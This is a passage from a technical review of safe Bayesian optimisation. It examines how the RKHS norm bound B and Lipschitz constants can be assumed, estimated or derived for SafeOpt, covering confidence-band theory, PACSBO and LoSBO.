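The norm bound B now also depends on the second derivative f″. With M = 1, L = 10 and ℓ = 0.2 as before, limiting |f″| to 100 gives B = 7.0, and limiting it to 1,000 gives B = 24.5. An engineer may know how much a score can change when a gain changes, but rarely knows how fast that rate of change can vary.

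For the squared exponential kernel, limits on derivatives within the interval cannot give a norm bound B. A nonzero constant function satisfies every such limit but lies outside this RKHS, as do both sine waves, because functions in the RKHS are analytic and approach zero far from the origin.

| Kernel on [0, 1], ℓ = 0.2 | Norm of sin(2πx) | Norm of sin(10πx) | Prior limits that yield a B |
|---|---|---|---|
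| Exponential | 1.8 | 7.1 | Height and slope |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | 1.7 | 15.2 | Height, slope and second derivative |
| Squared exponential | Infinite | Infinite | No limits on derivatives within the interval are enough |

The counterexample also fails with two inputs. Suppose the lower of two gains determines the score, so that f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂). On the unit square this function has height 1 and slope 1, but it has a kink along the diagonal. With two inputs, the exponential kernel requires one and a half square-integrable derivatives in the Sobolev sense, and a function with this kink has slightly fewer. Its norm is therefore infinite, so height and slope cannot give a value for B. The claim by Fiedler and colleagues is too strong for one input and a rough kernel, but it holds for the kernels people use with SafeOpt and the problems they apply it to.

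They suggest that the difficulty has received little attention in safe Bayesian optimisation because many other kernel methods never use a norm bound. For example, the standard theory of how fast support vector machines learn assumes that the target function lies in a suitable RKHS, but the algorithm does not need the function's norm as an input.

### What a wrong B does

If B is below the true norm, the proof no longer bounds the function part of the error by Bσ(x), so the certificate is void. This was the case in the earlier simulations that set B to a quarter of the true norm.

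If B is too large, the certificate is valid but exploration may stop. With a squared exponential kernel, a threshold of 0 and one noise-free trial that returns v, the band certifies the settings within a distance

ℓ · √(ln(1 + v²/B²)) ≈ ℓv/B

of the trial. Suppose D is a grid with spacing 0.01, ℓ = 0.2 and v = 0.8. Once B exceeds 16, the algorithm cannot certify any neighbour of its seed. Repeating a noise-free trial adds no information, so the search ends where it began.

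Setting B to a very large number therefore does not solve the problem, and Fiedler and colleagues add that it is unclear what "very large" would mean. For example, under the exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.2, B = 50 is seven times the norm of a sine wave with five cycles, but it is too small for a sine wave with fifty cycles, which has a norm of 70.

### A bump between the data points

The user could try to compute the norm of f from measurements. Suppose the measurements have no noise, and let v be the vector of measured values and K the kernel matrix at the measured points. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through these values, the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolant, has norm √(vᵀK⁻¹v). Since f passes through the same values, its norm is at least this large. The data therefore give a lower bound on the norm of f, and this bound can show that a proposed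 B is too small.

The lower bound can be far below the true norm. Eleven evenly spaced measurements of sin(10πx) from 0 to 1 are all zero, so the minimum-norm interpolant is the zero function and the lower bound is 0, although the function's norm under the exponential kernel is 7.1. With 21 evenly spaced measurements the lower bound rises to 6.4, and with 41 it reaches 6.9. A user who does not know f cannot tell how close the lower bound is to the true norm.

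No finite set of measurements can supply an upper bound. Take any function that fits the data and add a narrow triangular bump in the gap between two neighbouring measured settings. Every measurement stays the same. Under the exponential kernel, a bump of height H and half-width w has slope H/w and squared norm

H² (ℓ/w + w/(3ℓ)).

Narrowing a bump raises the function's slope and norm without limit, even if the bump is too low to matter for safety. With 1,000 evenly spaced measurements and ℓ = 0.2, a dip as deep as 2 fits between two neighbours if the user allows a norm of about 40 and a slope of 4,000. If the user instead asserts a norm bound of B = 10, the function can differ from the interpolant by at most 0.5 midway between the neighbours. Without B or a Lipschitz constant L, the measurements don't limit this difference.

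The argument also works in the RKHS of a smooth kernel, which contains no triangular bumps, because it only requires a function that vanishes at every measured setting. For any unmeasured setting x, the kernel bump k(·, x) minus its minimum-norm interpolant at the measured settings is such a function. Adding c times this function to the minimum-norm interpolant s of the data leaves all measured values unchanged and gives a squared norm of ‖s‖ₖ² + c²σ²(x), where σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation for noise-free data. The data are therefore compatible with any norm from ‖s‖ₖ upward.

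The same argument applies to L and to the number of derivatives. The steepest line between two measured points gives only a lower bound on L, and a bump with a kink can reduce the number of derivatives. Noise adds roughness to the data, so yᵀK⁻¹y is no longer a reliable lower bound on the squared norm. If the 41 measurements of sin(10πx) have independent errors with standard deviation 0.1, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is 51.2, while the true squared norm is 50.6.

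On a finite D, an algorithm that must stay safe but knows only that the norm is finite, with no numerical bound, will almost never leave the seed set S₀. Suppose the algorithm stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ for every f that has a finite norm and is safe on S₀. Take any such f, and let g equal f on S₀ and lie below h everywhere else. With a strictly positive definite kernel, such as any in the table above, g also has a finite norm. As long as the algorithm stays inside S₀, its measurements have the same distribution under f and g, so it leaves S₀ with the same probability under both. Under g, leaving S₀ means an unsafe trial, so this probability is at most δ, even if f is safe everywhere by a wide margin.

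### Honest confidence bands

Since the 1990s, statisticians have studied whether a band can start wide and narrow by itself with more data if f is smooth. They call a band honest if it has the promised coverage for every function in a stated class and the sample size this requires does not depend on the function. They call it adaptive if its width is close to the best possible for the actual smoothness of f.

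Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, studied intervals for f(0), the value of an unknown probability density f at 0, based on n independent draws from f. The user assumes that the kth derivative of f never exceeds M, and the interval must contain f(0) with probability at least 1 − δ for every such density. Low proved that the interval's average length then shrinks no faster than n^(−k/(2k+1)) at every density that is positive at 0 and has a kth derivative strictly below M, even an infinitely differentiable one. With k = 1 and a million draws, n^(−1/3) is 0.01. For a very smooth density, an interval that could use the smoothness might approach n^(−1/2), or 0.001, apart from constants.

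The proof uses a bump of height proportional to n^(−k/(2k+1)) and width proportional to n^(−1/(2k+1)). At this size, the kth derivative stays within the assumed limit, but n draws are too few to detect the bump reliably. The interval must cover f(0) with and without the bump, and the values in between, so its average length must be comparable to the bump's height. Low notes that the same analysis works for regression, the kind of problem SafeOpt has to solve.

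Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, asked which densities prevent a confidence band over a whole interval from adapting to smoothness. They compared a class of smooth densities with a larger class of rougher ones, using the same known bound on a Hölder norm for both. Adaptation fails because of rough densities that lie very close to smooth ones. An honest adaptive band exists if and only if the user excludes all rough densities within a certain distance of the smooth class. This distance shrinks like (ln n/n)^(r/(2r+1)), where r is the smoothness of the rougher class. An adaptive band could be used to test whether a density is rough, and no test can detect roughness below that distance.

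Another result from Hoffmann and Nickl is the closest parallel to the choice of B because it concerns the size bound itself. Suppose the user knows the smoothness r, between 0 and 1, but not the bound on the Hölder norm. The width an honest band needs grows with a power of that bound, so no single band can have the best width for every possible value of the bound. They conclude that nobody can reliably estimate the bound without further assumptions.

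They also construct an adaptive band that eventually reaches its nominal coverage for each fixed f, without excluding any functions. They call this band "dishonest" because the sample size it needs depends on f. Safe exploration cannot use such a guarantee, because the algorithm must take its first steps away from the seed after very few measurements, with no way to check whether they are enough.

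Fitting the smoothness to the data, which is common practice, has the same problem. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, chose the smoothness of a Gaussian prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, the criterion GP users apply to the length scale. They describe f by coefficients θ₁, θ₂, … of components of increasing frequency, each observed with noise. They construct a function whose coefficients follow a regular pattern interrupted by ever longer gaps of zeros. At certain sample sizes, the noise hides everything beyond a gap, so the fitted prior is too smooth and the credible set is too small. Along this sequence of sample sizes, the probability that the set contains f tends to zero, even if the user enlarges the set by a slowly growing factor.

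### The same limit for bandits

The theorems on confidence bands concern data that arrive independently of any decisions. In a bandit problem, an algorithm uses earlier results to choose each setting, as SafeOpt does, and tries to keep its cumulative regret low. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that no strategy for minimizing cumulative regret adapts optimally to unknown smoothness.

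*Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji, 2019) calculates how much regret increases when the smoothness of f is unknown. If f has a known Lipschitz constant around its maximum, the best guaranteed regret after T trials grows like T^(2/3). Hadiji's algorithm, which needs no information about smoothness, can achieve T^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. Any algorithm with a better rate on these functions must have a worse rate on smoother ones. For a million trials, the two rates give 10,000 and about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. To keep regret low on smooth functions, an algorithm must spend few trials in regions that look poor, so it will usually miss a narrow peak there. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) uses a similar construction for an unknown smoothness constant instead of an unknown exponent, which is closer to not knowing L.

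These theorems limit performance and do not directly concern safety. Hadiji explains that they no longer apply if only the quality of the final recommendation counts, because exploration then carries no penalty. Adaptation is possible in that setting, up to logarithmic factors. In safe exploration a single bad trial is a failure, so an algorithm has even less freedom to search for narrow features than one that only tries to keep its regret low.

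### Assumptions that exclude the bump

To escape these theorems, the user has to rule out hidden bumps by assumption, for example by restricting the shape of f. Low cites confidence intervals by Hengartner and Stark that adapt to unknown smoothness, up to Lipschitz continuity, if the function is monotone. Between two measured settings, a monotone function stays between its values at those settings, so every setting between two safe ones is safe, without a norm bound. But safe exploration also has to move beyond the settings it has tried. If f falls as a gain increases, monotonicity certifies all gains below a safe one but doesn't show how far the gain can safely rise.

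Self-similarity is a more general assumption. It requires f to be about equally rough at coarse and fine scales, so that the visible part of f reveals the size of the hidden part. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) constructs honest adaptive bands under a condition of this type. Szabó and colleagues use a weaker version, the polished tail condition:

θ_N² + θ_(N+1)² + … ≤ L₀ · (θ_N² + … + θ_(ρN)²) for all N ≥ N₀.

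The energy in all frequencies from N upwards must be at most L₀ times the energy in the block from N to ρN. Functions with long gaps in their frequencies violate this condition. If f satisfies it and the user enlarges the credible set by a suitable constant factor, the probability that the set contains f tends to one.

Szabó and colleagues argue that the condition excludes little, because draws from any of their priors satisfy it with probability one for some N₀, and imposing it makes estimation hardly any easier. Hoffmann and Nickl likewise found that the functions they had to exclude have very small probability under natural priors. These arguments are convincing if one already accepts a random model of f, but weaker when f describes a fixed machine. If a controller's performance varies smoothly with its gains except in a narrow band where the machine resonates, f has little fine-scale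 structure overall and one sharp dip. A safety certificate should protect against this kind of function, but self-similarity may exclude it.

The assumption also introduces the constants L₀, N₀ and ρ, which finite data cannot confirm, just as they cannot confirm B. The credible sets in this theorem are balls that limit the total squared error but do not bound the error at each setting, so they can include a function with a deep dip if the dip is narrow enough.

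For bandits, Locatelli and Carpentier showed that extra information can restore optimal adaptation. Hadiji's example is knowing the maximum value of f. An algorithm can use that value to determine whether a better setting remains to be found, but not how low f might fall at the next setting it tries.

A user can also choose to assume a rougher function than the true one, which statisticians call undersmoothing. Szabó and colleagues report that priors rougher than the truth typically give good coverage but a less accurate estimate. Entering a short length scale or a large B applies the same idea. But the user still has to know how rough f could be, because a model rougher than one machine's function may be too smooth for another's.

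## Estimating the norm under extra assumptions

Several teams have tried to compute B from measurements rather than assume it. Measurements alone are not enough, because the function could have a narrow bump between the measured settings, so each method adds an assumption that makes such a bump impossible or improbable. The user then has to justify that assumption instead of a value for B.

### Extrapolating the interpolant's norm

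As noise-free measurements become denser, the lower bound from the minimum-norm interpolant rises towards ‖f‖ₖ, so a user could track the bound and estimate where it will level off. Wenzel and colleagues credit this idea to *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020). That paper gives no systematic procedure for it, and its error bounds still take B as given.

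Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, assume that the norm approaches its limit exponentially, fit a curve to the first two values and use the curve's limit as B. They call this "only a heuristic", and their guarantee assumes that it works.

Extrapolating from two values can underestimate the norm. In the earlier example of sin(10πx), whose true norm is 7.1, all measurements are zero with both 6 and 11 evenly spaced settings, so the extrapolated B is zero.

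### Reading the norm from the convergence rate

Wenzel and colleagues replaced the assumed curve with a theorem. Their premise is that f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires. In the earlier notation, f = Σⱼ √ηⱼ zⱼ φⱼ belongs to the RKHS if Σⱼ zⱼ² is finite. They require that, for some ϑ between 1 and 2,

Σⱼ zⱼ² / ηⱼ^(ϑ−1)

is finite too. Since the weights ηⱼ shrink towards zero, the coefficients of the fast waves must now shrink quickly as well. The user does not need to know ϑ.

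Let h be the largest distance from any setting to the nearest measured one, and let s be the interpolant. If the RKHS is a Sobolev space of order τ, then by the theorem ‖f − s‖ₖ shrinks at least as fast as h^((ϑ′−1)τ) for every ϑ′ below ϑ. The converse also holds, so we can infer how smooth f is from the rate of convergence.

The first of their two algorithms uses the fact that f − s is orthogonal to s, which gives

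‖f‖ₖ² = ‖s‖ₖ² + ‖f − s‖ₖ².

The user can compute the first term on the right, and the second shrinks as a power of h. The algorithm therefore fits c − c′hᵇ to the squared norms of interpolants on finer and finer grids, and returns √c as the estimated norm. For sin(10πx), grids of 21, 41 and 81 settings give squared norms of 40.8, 48.0 and 49.9. The fitted curve levels off at 50.7, so the estimated norm is 7.12, compared with a true norm of 7.11.

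The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. Each grid contains the previous one, so the squared norm of f equals that of the first interpolant plus the squared norms of all later changes between successive interpolants. The algorithm fits a power law to the observed changes and sums the predicted changes as a geometric series.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one input, with up to 513 measurements, and on three functions of two inputs, with up to 81 per axis. The table shows some cases where they could calculate the true norm.

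| Function on [−1, 1] | Matérn α | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx) | 1/2 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | 3/2 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | 5/2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |
| (x² − 1)² | 5/2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |

They write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound on the known norms, but the first row is an exception. The exact norm formula given earlier for this kernel confirms the true value of 4.49880. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that the method estimates an upper bound rather than proving one. A least-squares fit passes through the middle of the observed changes, so the total can be above or below the norm.

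Assuming smoothness does not rule out a hidden bump either, because an arbitrarily smooth bump can fit between two measured settings. The theorem describes the limit of ever finer grids and does not specify how fine a particular grid has to be. The wave sin(10πx) shows a clear convergence rate from 21 settings onwards, but with 6 and 11 settings there is nothing to fit. The user therefore also has to assume that the grid is already fine enough. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are partly heuristic on finite data, and compare this to using the normal distribution for averages of finite samples.

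The method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid covering all of D. With six inputs, 81 settings per axis would mean about 280 billion measurements. The method covers Sobolev kernels such as the Matérn family but not the squared exponential kernel, for which nobody has yet proved a sharp converse.

A user who could safely measure f everywhere would not need safe exploration. The method instead suits problems where measuring f is only a computation. In model predictive control, for example, a controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which can take too long. An engineer can evaluate this controller offline at many states and replace it with a fast interpolant, but bounding the interpolant's error requires a norm bound.

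Wenzel and colleagues tried this on the controller of a simulated chemical reactor. The first algorithm estimated a norm of 46. They then interpolated the controller from 50 random states, and the error stayed within the resulting bound at all 10,000 points of a test grid. This is a weak test of the estimate. With this norm and their kernel, the bound is already about 14 at a distance of 0.01 from an isolated measurement, so a much smaller norm might also have passed.

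### Band-limited functions

For one class of functions, a finite sample does give a valid norm bound. Csáji and Horváth (2022), in *Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Bands with Paley-Wiener Kernels for Band-Limited Functions*, assume that f contains no waves above a known frequency η. Such functions form an RKHS with the kernel

k(x, x′) = sin(η(x − x′)) / (π(x − x′)).

For this kernel, k̂(ω) equals 1 at every frequency up to η, so the norm does not penalise fast waves more than slow ones. It reduces to the energy of the function:

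‖f‖ₖ² = ∫ f(x)² dx.

Random sampling can estimate this integral. Csáji and Horváth assume that the settings are independent and uniformly distributed on [0, 1], that |f(x)| ≤ 1 there, and that f has energy of at most δ₀ outside this interval. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value. Without measurement noise, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

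‖f‖ₖ² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + δ₀.

Suppose 100 measurements have a mean square of 0.5, with δ = 0.01 and δ₀ = 0.01. The middle term is then 0.15, and the bound gives B = 0.81. Even without measurements, the premises imply a norm of at most √1.01, or about 1.005, because a function that stays between −1 and 1 has energy of at most 1 on an interval of length 1, so the 100 measurements lower B by only about a fifth.

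The strongest assumption is the frequency limit, which also bounds the slope of f: |f′(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · √(η³/(3π)). An engineer may know the highest frequency in a time-varying signal, but such a limit is harder to justify when x is a controller gain and f(x) is a performance score.

With noisy measurements, Csáji and Horváth first construct a region that contains, with a chosen probability, the true values at some of the measured settings. For any candidate list of true values, they calculate the implied noise and randomly flip its signs many times. They reject the candidate if the original data look extreme among the altered versions. They then derive a norm bound from the remaining candidates. This procedure requires the noise to be symmetric about zero and independent of the settings, but it doesn't need a noise constant R. *Improving Kernel-Based Nonasymptotic Simultaneous Confidence Bands*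 (Csáji and Horváth, 2024) removes the symmetry requirement by shuffling the noise instead of flipping its signs, and also tightens the norm estimate.

Neither version fits a SafeOpt run, because the algorithm chooses its settings from earlier results, and settings drawn at random from the whole range would include unsafe ones.

### Random functions that fit the data

An estimator for safe exploration must work with a few noisy measurements from the safe set. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that match these measurements up to noise and examines their norms. Each function ρ is a weighted sum of N kernel bumps. The first t bumps are centered at the settings already tried, and their weights make ρ match the data. The other bumps have random centers in D and random weights between −ᾱ and ᾱ.

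Without noise, ρ equals the minimum-norm interpolant plus a random function that is zero at every measured setting. The data place no limit on this second part, so its size depends on how the user generates the random functions.

PACSBO assumes that the norm of f is at most the average norm of these random functions. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit on that average from a finite number of functions. The theorem's failure probability δ covers only the error in this simulated average, not the possibility that f has an above-average norm. The user can shrink the error by generating more functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the method required B to be at least 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. Tokmak and colleagues left a proof of safety to future work.

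That proof came in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, by the same team and Kiran Krishnan, under a different premise. Given the data so far, the norm of f must be an independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Before each trial, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. A neural network predicts the norm of f from the norm of μ and the density of the measurements.
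2. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and sorts them by norm.
3. It discards a fixed number of the largest norms and takes the largest remaining one as B. If the network's prediction is higher, it discards fewer, so that B is never below the prediction.
4. It compares this B with the one from the previous trial and keeps one of them.
5. It computes β and the safe set from B and selects the next setting as SafeOpt does.

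The guarantee does not rely on the network, which can only raise the estimate. The number of discarded norms comes from scenario theory, which uses random samples to make guarantees about an unseen case. The user chooses γ, the allowed probability that B is too small, and κ, the allowed probability that the 1,000 random functions are unrepresentative.

At the published settings, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the algorithm may discard 78 norms. To see why, let q be the norm that 10 per cent of all such random functions exceed. Once 78 norms are discarded, B can be below q only if at most 78 of the 1,000 functions exceed q. The expected number is 100, and the probability of 78 or fewer is just under 1 per cent. So with confidence 0.99, at least 90 per cent of the distribution of norms lies at or below B. By the premise, the norm of f is another draw from this distribution, so it is at most B with probability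 at least 0.9.

Since δ = 0.01, the noise bound holds with probability 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees safety with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, at confidence 0.99. SafeOpt with a correct B and the same δ guarantees safety with probability 0.99. Almost all of the extra risk comes from γ. With the same 1,000 functions, the user could have set γ to about 0.007, but the algorithm could then discard only one norm, and B would be larger.

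### What the premise asserts

The experiments use ᾱ = 1 and, on the full range of one input, N = 500. Before there are any data, a function generated with these settings has a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13. It would reach the paper's worst case of 500 only if all 500 bumps sat in the same place with a weight of 1. With the paper's usual kernel, hardly any functions have a norm above 30. If the user lowers ᾱ to 0.1, the typical norm falls to 1.3, so choosing N and ᾱ is much like choosing B.

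The team concedes that f is fixed in SafeOpt's original setting, that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it, and that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". Unlike draws from a GP, these random functions have finite norms, so a band based on B can cover them. But the 0.9 is an average over functions, as under the GP premise, so it need not hold for a particular machine whose function has an unusually large norm.

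### Which estimate to keep

The pseudocode for the fourth step contains an error. As printed, it keeps the larger of the new and the previous B. Because the run starts with B₀ = ∞, every later estimate would be infinite, and the algorithm could never leave its seed set. The proofs in the appendix use the smaller value, which fits both the infinite starting value and the experiments, where the estimates become tighter with more data.

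However, keeping the smaller estimate leaves a gap in the proof. The paper argues that an estimate that was valid at one trial remains valid at the next, but the smallest of several estimates is too low if any of them is. If two estimates each fail with probability 0.1, the smaller one can fail with probability up to 0.2. To extend the result to the whole run, the paper notes that the estimates never increase and so form a supermartingale, then bounds the probability of a failure anywhere in the run by the probability of a failure at a single trial. This bound does not follow when each new estimate adds another chance of error. The argument supports a probability of 0.891 for a fresh estimate at one trial, but not for a run of 50 trials.

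The printed rule would close this gap if the run started from B₀ = 0. B could then never fall below its first value, so if the first estimate was high enough, all later ones would be too, but new data could never tighten the estimate. Alternatively, the user could divide γ and κ among the trials, which requires more random functions and leads to larger estimates.

### Local norms

Using a single B for the whole of D can make the algorithm far too cautious where f is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives an example with a local norm of 0.15 on the left of the function's range, 10.13 in the middle and 0.16 on the right. Control problems often produce functions like this. A system that multiplies its state by 0.9999 at every step returns to rest, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 drifts away exponentially. Performance changes abruptly where the factor crosses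 1, and much of the steep region consists of unsafe settings that the algorithm should never try.

PACSBO estimates one norm for the region spanned by the tried settings, one for a region 10 per cent larger and one for all of D. Using separate regions brings no benefit if the seeds lie at opposite ends of the range, since the first region is then the whole range. The later algorithm places several cubes of increasing width around each tried setting. It estimates a norm in every cube, finds the best candidate there and then tries the most uncertain of these candidates. A separate grid over each cube also lets it take much finer steps when there are many inputs.

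Tokmak and colleagues' claim that "locality does not impact safety" holds only if the estimate is high enough in every region the algorithm uses. In the later paper, the number of random bumps shrinks with the region, so early in a run a cube of width 0.1 gets 50 bumps instead of 500. Before any data are included, this lowers the typical norm of the random functions from 13 to 4. If the boundary of stability runs through such a cube and all measurements come from the smooth side, the true local norm may be much larger than the estimate from the random functions.

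The guarantee also applies to each region separately. With three cubes per tried setting, 30 settings produce 90 cubes in addition to D, and an underestimate in any of these regions can lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting as safe.

### Tests in simulation and on a pendulum

To test the estimator, the team generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and added measurements at random settings. The estimate fell below the true norm in 2 cases (1 per cent), well within the 10 per cent that γ allows, so the gap in the proof caused no visible harm in this test. But the test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, and their norms were below the typical 13, so the premise was either nearly true or conservative. The test also took measurements from the whole range, while a safe run collects them near the seed.

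In a second test, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the available trials when B was five times too large (B = 25), and it tried unsafe settings when B was five times too small (B = 1). The new algorithm, using local norms, found the optimum without an unsafe trial. The test did not include SafeOpt with B = 5 or a moderately cautious value such as 8, so it does not show how much estimation improves on a reasonable guess.

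In a more revealing test, Tokmak and colleagues gave PACSBO a bad prior. They set ᾱ to 0.04 for a function of norm 2, which made the random functions far too smooth, and gave SafeOpt B = 0.4. SafeOpt made unsafe trials and PACSBO did not. They explain that the theoretical bound has little value when ᾱ is this small, but that the neural network's prediction can still be reasonable. The network, which has no guarantee, probably kept PACSBO safe in this test.

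The later paper also tested the algorithms on six simulated control tasks with one to eight inputs. For each task, the team trained a controller by reinforcement learning and then changed the physics, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander or lengthening the pole on a cart. The algorithms then had to learn a constant correction to the controller's actions. The new algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without a safety violation. SafeOpt with a small B often violated the constraint, for instance by crashing the lander, and with a large B it mostly explored little or stopped early. In the two largest tasks, a simulated cheetah and an ant, SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small B, because its grid was too coarse. The new algorithm's advantage in those two tasks therefore came at least partly from its finer local grids rather than from a better norm estimate.

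On hardware, both algorithms tuned two gains of a controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod on a rotating arm. PACSBO collected 15 samples and the later algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and neither had a failure. These runs cannot show whether the estimates of B were high enough, because the true norm for the pendulum is unknown and an algorithm can stay safe even when B is too small, as in most of the earlier simulated runs with B = 2.5.

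## Lipschitz constants: assumed, derived and estimated

A user can avoid estimating the norm bound B by basing the safety argument on the Lipschitz constant L, which SafeOpt already requires. The safety guarantee then depends on how well the user can determine L.

### Where a slope limit comes from

L has units that an engineer can interpret. For example, if x is a gain and f(x) is a tracking score, L = 3 means that changing the gain by 0.1 cannot lower the score by more than 0.3. Someone who has tuned similar controllers can judge whether that is plausible. They cannot interpret a norm this way until the user fixes a kernel and a length scale.

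A Lipschitz constant can sometimes be derived from physics. Suppose x is the speed at which a car approaches a wall and f(x) is the distance left when it stops. A car that brakes at a constant rate a needs x²/(2a) metres to stop, so the slope of f has magnitude x/a. If the speed never exceeds 20 metres per second and the brakes always achieve at least 5 metres per second squared, then L = 4 metres per (metre per second) is valid, even if a is not known exactly.

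L also depends on how the user measures distance. Suppose a score changes by at most 3 per unit of one gain and 30 per unit of another. With Euclidean distance, L has to be about 30 in every direction, which makes the steps in the first gain ten times shorter than necessary. The proofs work for any distance, so the user can set d(x, x′) = 3|x₁ − x′₁| + 30|x₂ − x′₂| and L = 1.

Most controllers have no formula for the Lipschitz constant L. In their 2025 summary, Fiedler and colleagues suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and add that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. Stenger and colleagues also recommend simulation, or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input, but they warn that finding an upper bound in practice "is not trivial".

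A simulator can predict scores accurately and still get their slopes wrong. If the true score equals the simulated one plus 0.05·sin(100x), the simulator is never off by more than 0.05, but the slopes can differ by as much as 5. Adding a Lipschitz constant for the simulator's error to the simulator's own constant gives a valid L, but the user has to get the error's constant from a source other than the simulator.

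### What the norm already implies about the slope

A user who asserts a norm bound has already said something about slopes. By the reproducing property,

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ · d_k(x, x′),

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and

d_k(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls d_k the kernel metric. It measures how far apart two settings are from the kernel's point of view. The norm of f is therefore a Lipschitz constant for this distance, whatever the kernel. To get an ordinary L, the user has to compare d_k with the ordinary distance d:

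| Kernel | Largest change of f over a distance d | Implied L |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | At most B·d/ℓ | B/ℓ |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | At most √3·B·d/ℓ | √3·B/ℓ |
| Exponential | At most B·√(2d/ℓ) | None |

The exponential kernel gives no L because its bound on the change in f grows like the square root of distance near zero, where a square root is infinitely steep. With B = 10 and ℓ = 0.2, the bound allows f to change by 1 over a distance of 0.001. Some functions in this RKHS, such as |x − 0.5|^0.75 on the interval from 0 to 1, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Fiedler proves more generally that if a kernel is Lipschitz continuous, the functions in its RKHS are guaranteed only this square-root continuity.

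He also proposes a test for kernels whose functions are all Lipschitz continuous, but the result (Theorem 5.1) is false as printed in the October 2023 preprint. The test is whether the kernel can be written as a sum Σᵢ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x′) in which all the fᵢ share one Lipschitz constant. The functions sin(ix)/i, for i = 1, 2, 3, …, all have Lipschitz constant 1 on the interval from 0 to π, yet the kernel they form is a multiple of the Brownian bridge kernel, which allows the same square-root changes as the exponential kernel. The proof bounds a sum of absolute values by the square root of the sum of squares, but that inequality holds only in the other direction. A user who needs a Lipschitz constant would do better to compare d_k with d directly.

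For the squared exponential kernel, the norm bound B already implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ, so a separate L adds information only if it is smaller. It can then add a lot, because the norm adds up features from the whole range of settings, whereas L depends only on the steepest point. For example, a single kernel bump with ℓ = 1 has norm 1, so B/ℓ is 1, and its steepest slope is 0.61. A hundred such bumps far apart have norm 10, so B/ℓ rises to 10, but the steepest slope is still 0.61.

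The two numbers can also be inconsistent. With B = 10 and ℓ = 0.5, the norm bound implies that no slope exceeds 20. If the user enters L = 30 because slopes near 30 occur on this machine, the norm bound is false. SafeOpt would still run, but its safety guarantee would depend on that false bound.

### Certifying with L alone

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), which Fiedler and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the GP from the safety argument. The user supplies L, a safe seed set and a number E that the noise never exceeds in size. After a trial at xₜ returns yₜ, the algorithm adds every setting x for which

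yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

The proof takes one line:

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L·d(xₜ, x) = yₜ − εₜ − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

The first inequality uses L and the second uses E. Since the seeds are safe and each trial adds only safe settings, every trial in the run is safe.

Suppose h = 0, E = 0.1, L = 3 and a trial returns 1. The true value is at least 0.9, so the rule certifies every point within a distance of 0.3. If the true constant is 4, f could be as low as 0.9 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.3 at the edge of that region, and the measurement justifies a radius of at most 0.225.

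This certificate has no δ, so the run is safe with certainty if L and E are valid. The proof does not use the kernel, the length scale or β, so a wrong choice of any of them cannot cause an unsafe trial. Such failures have happened on hardware. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by wrong GP hyperparameters. In LoSBO the GP only chooses which certified setting to try next, so the user can refit the kernel or change β during a run.

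Fiedler and colleagues do not claim the safety argument as new. Control engineers have long used it in system identification, which builds models of machines from measured data, and Sergeyev and colleagues had already studied a similar deterministic method in 2020 for functions of one input. Given only L, E and the measurements, no rule can certify more. The lower bound

maxᵢ (yᵢ − E − L·d(xᵢ, x))

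is itself a function with Lipschitz constant L, and it agrees with every measurement to within E. The true f could be that function, so a setting where it lies below h might really be unsafe.

The rule also works with any other limit on how far f can fall over a distance d in place of L·d, as long as that limit is continuous, starts at zero and grows with d. A user with the exponential kernel and a trusted B could therefore use B·√(2d/ℓ).

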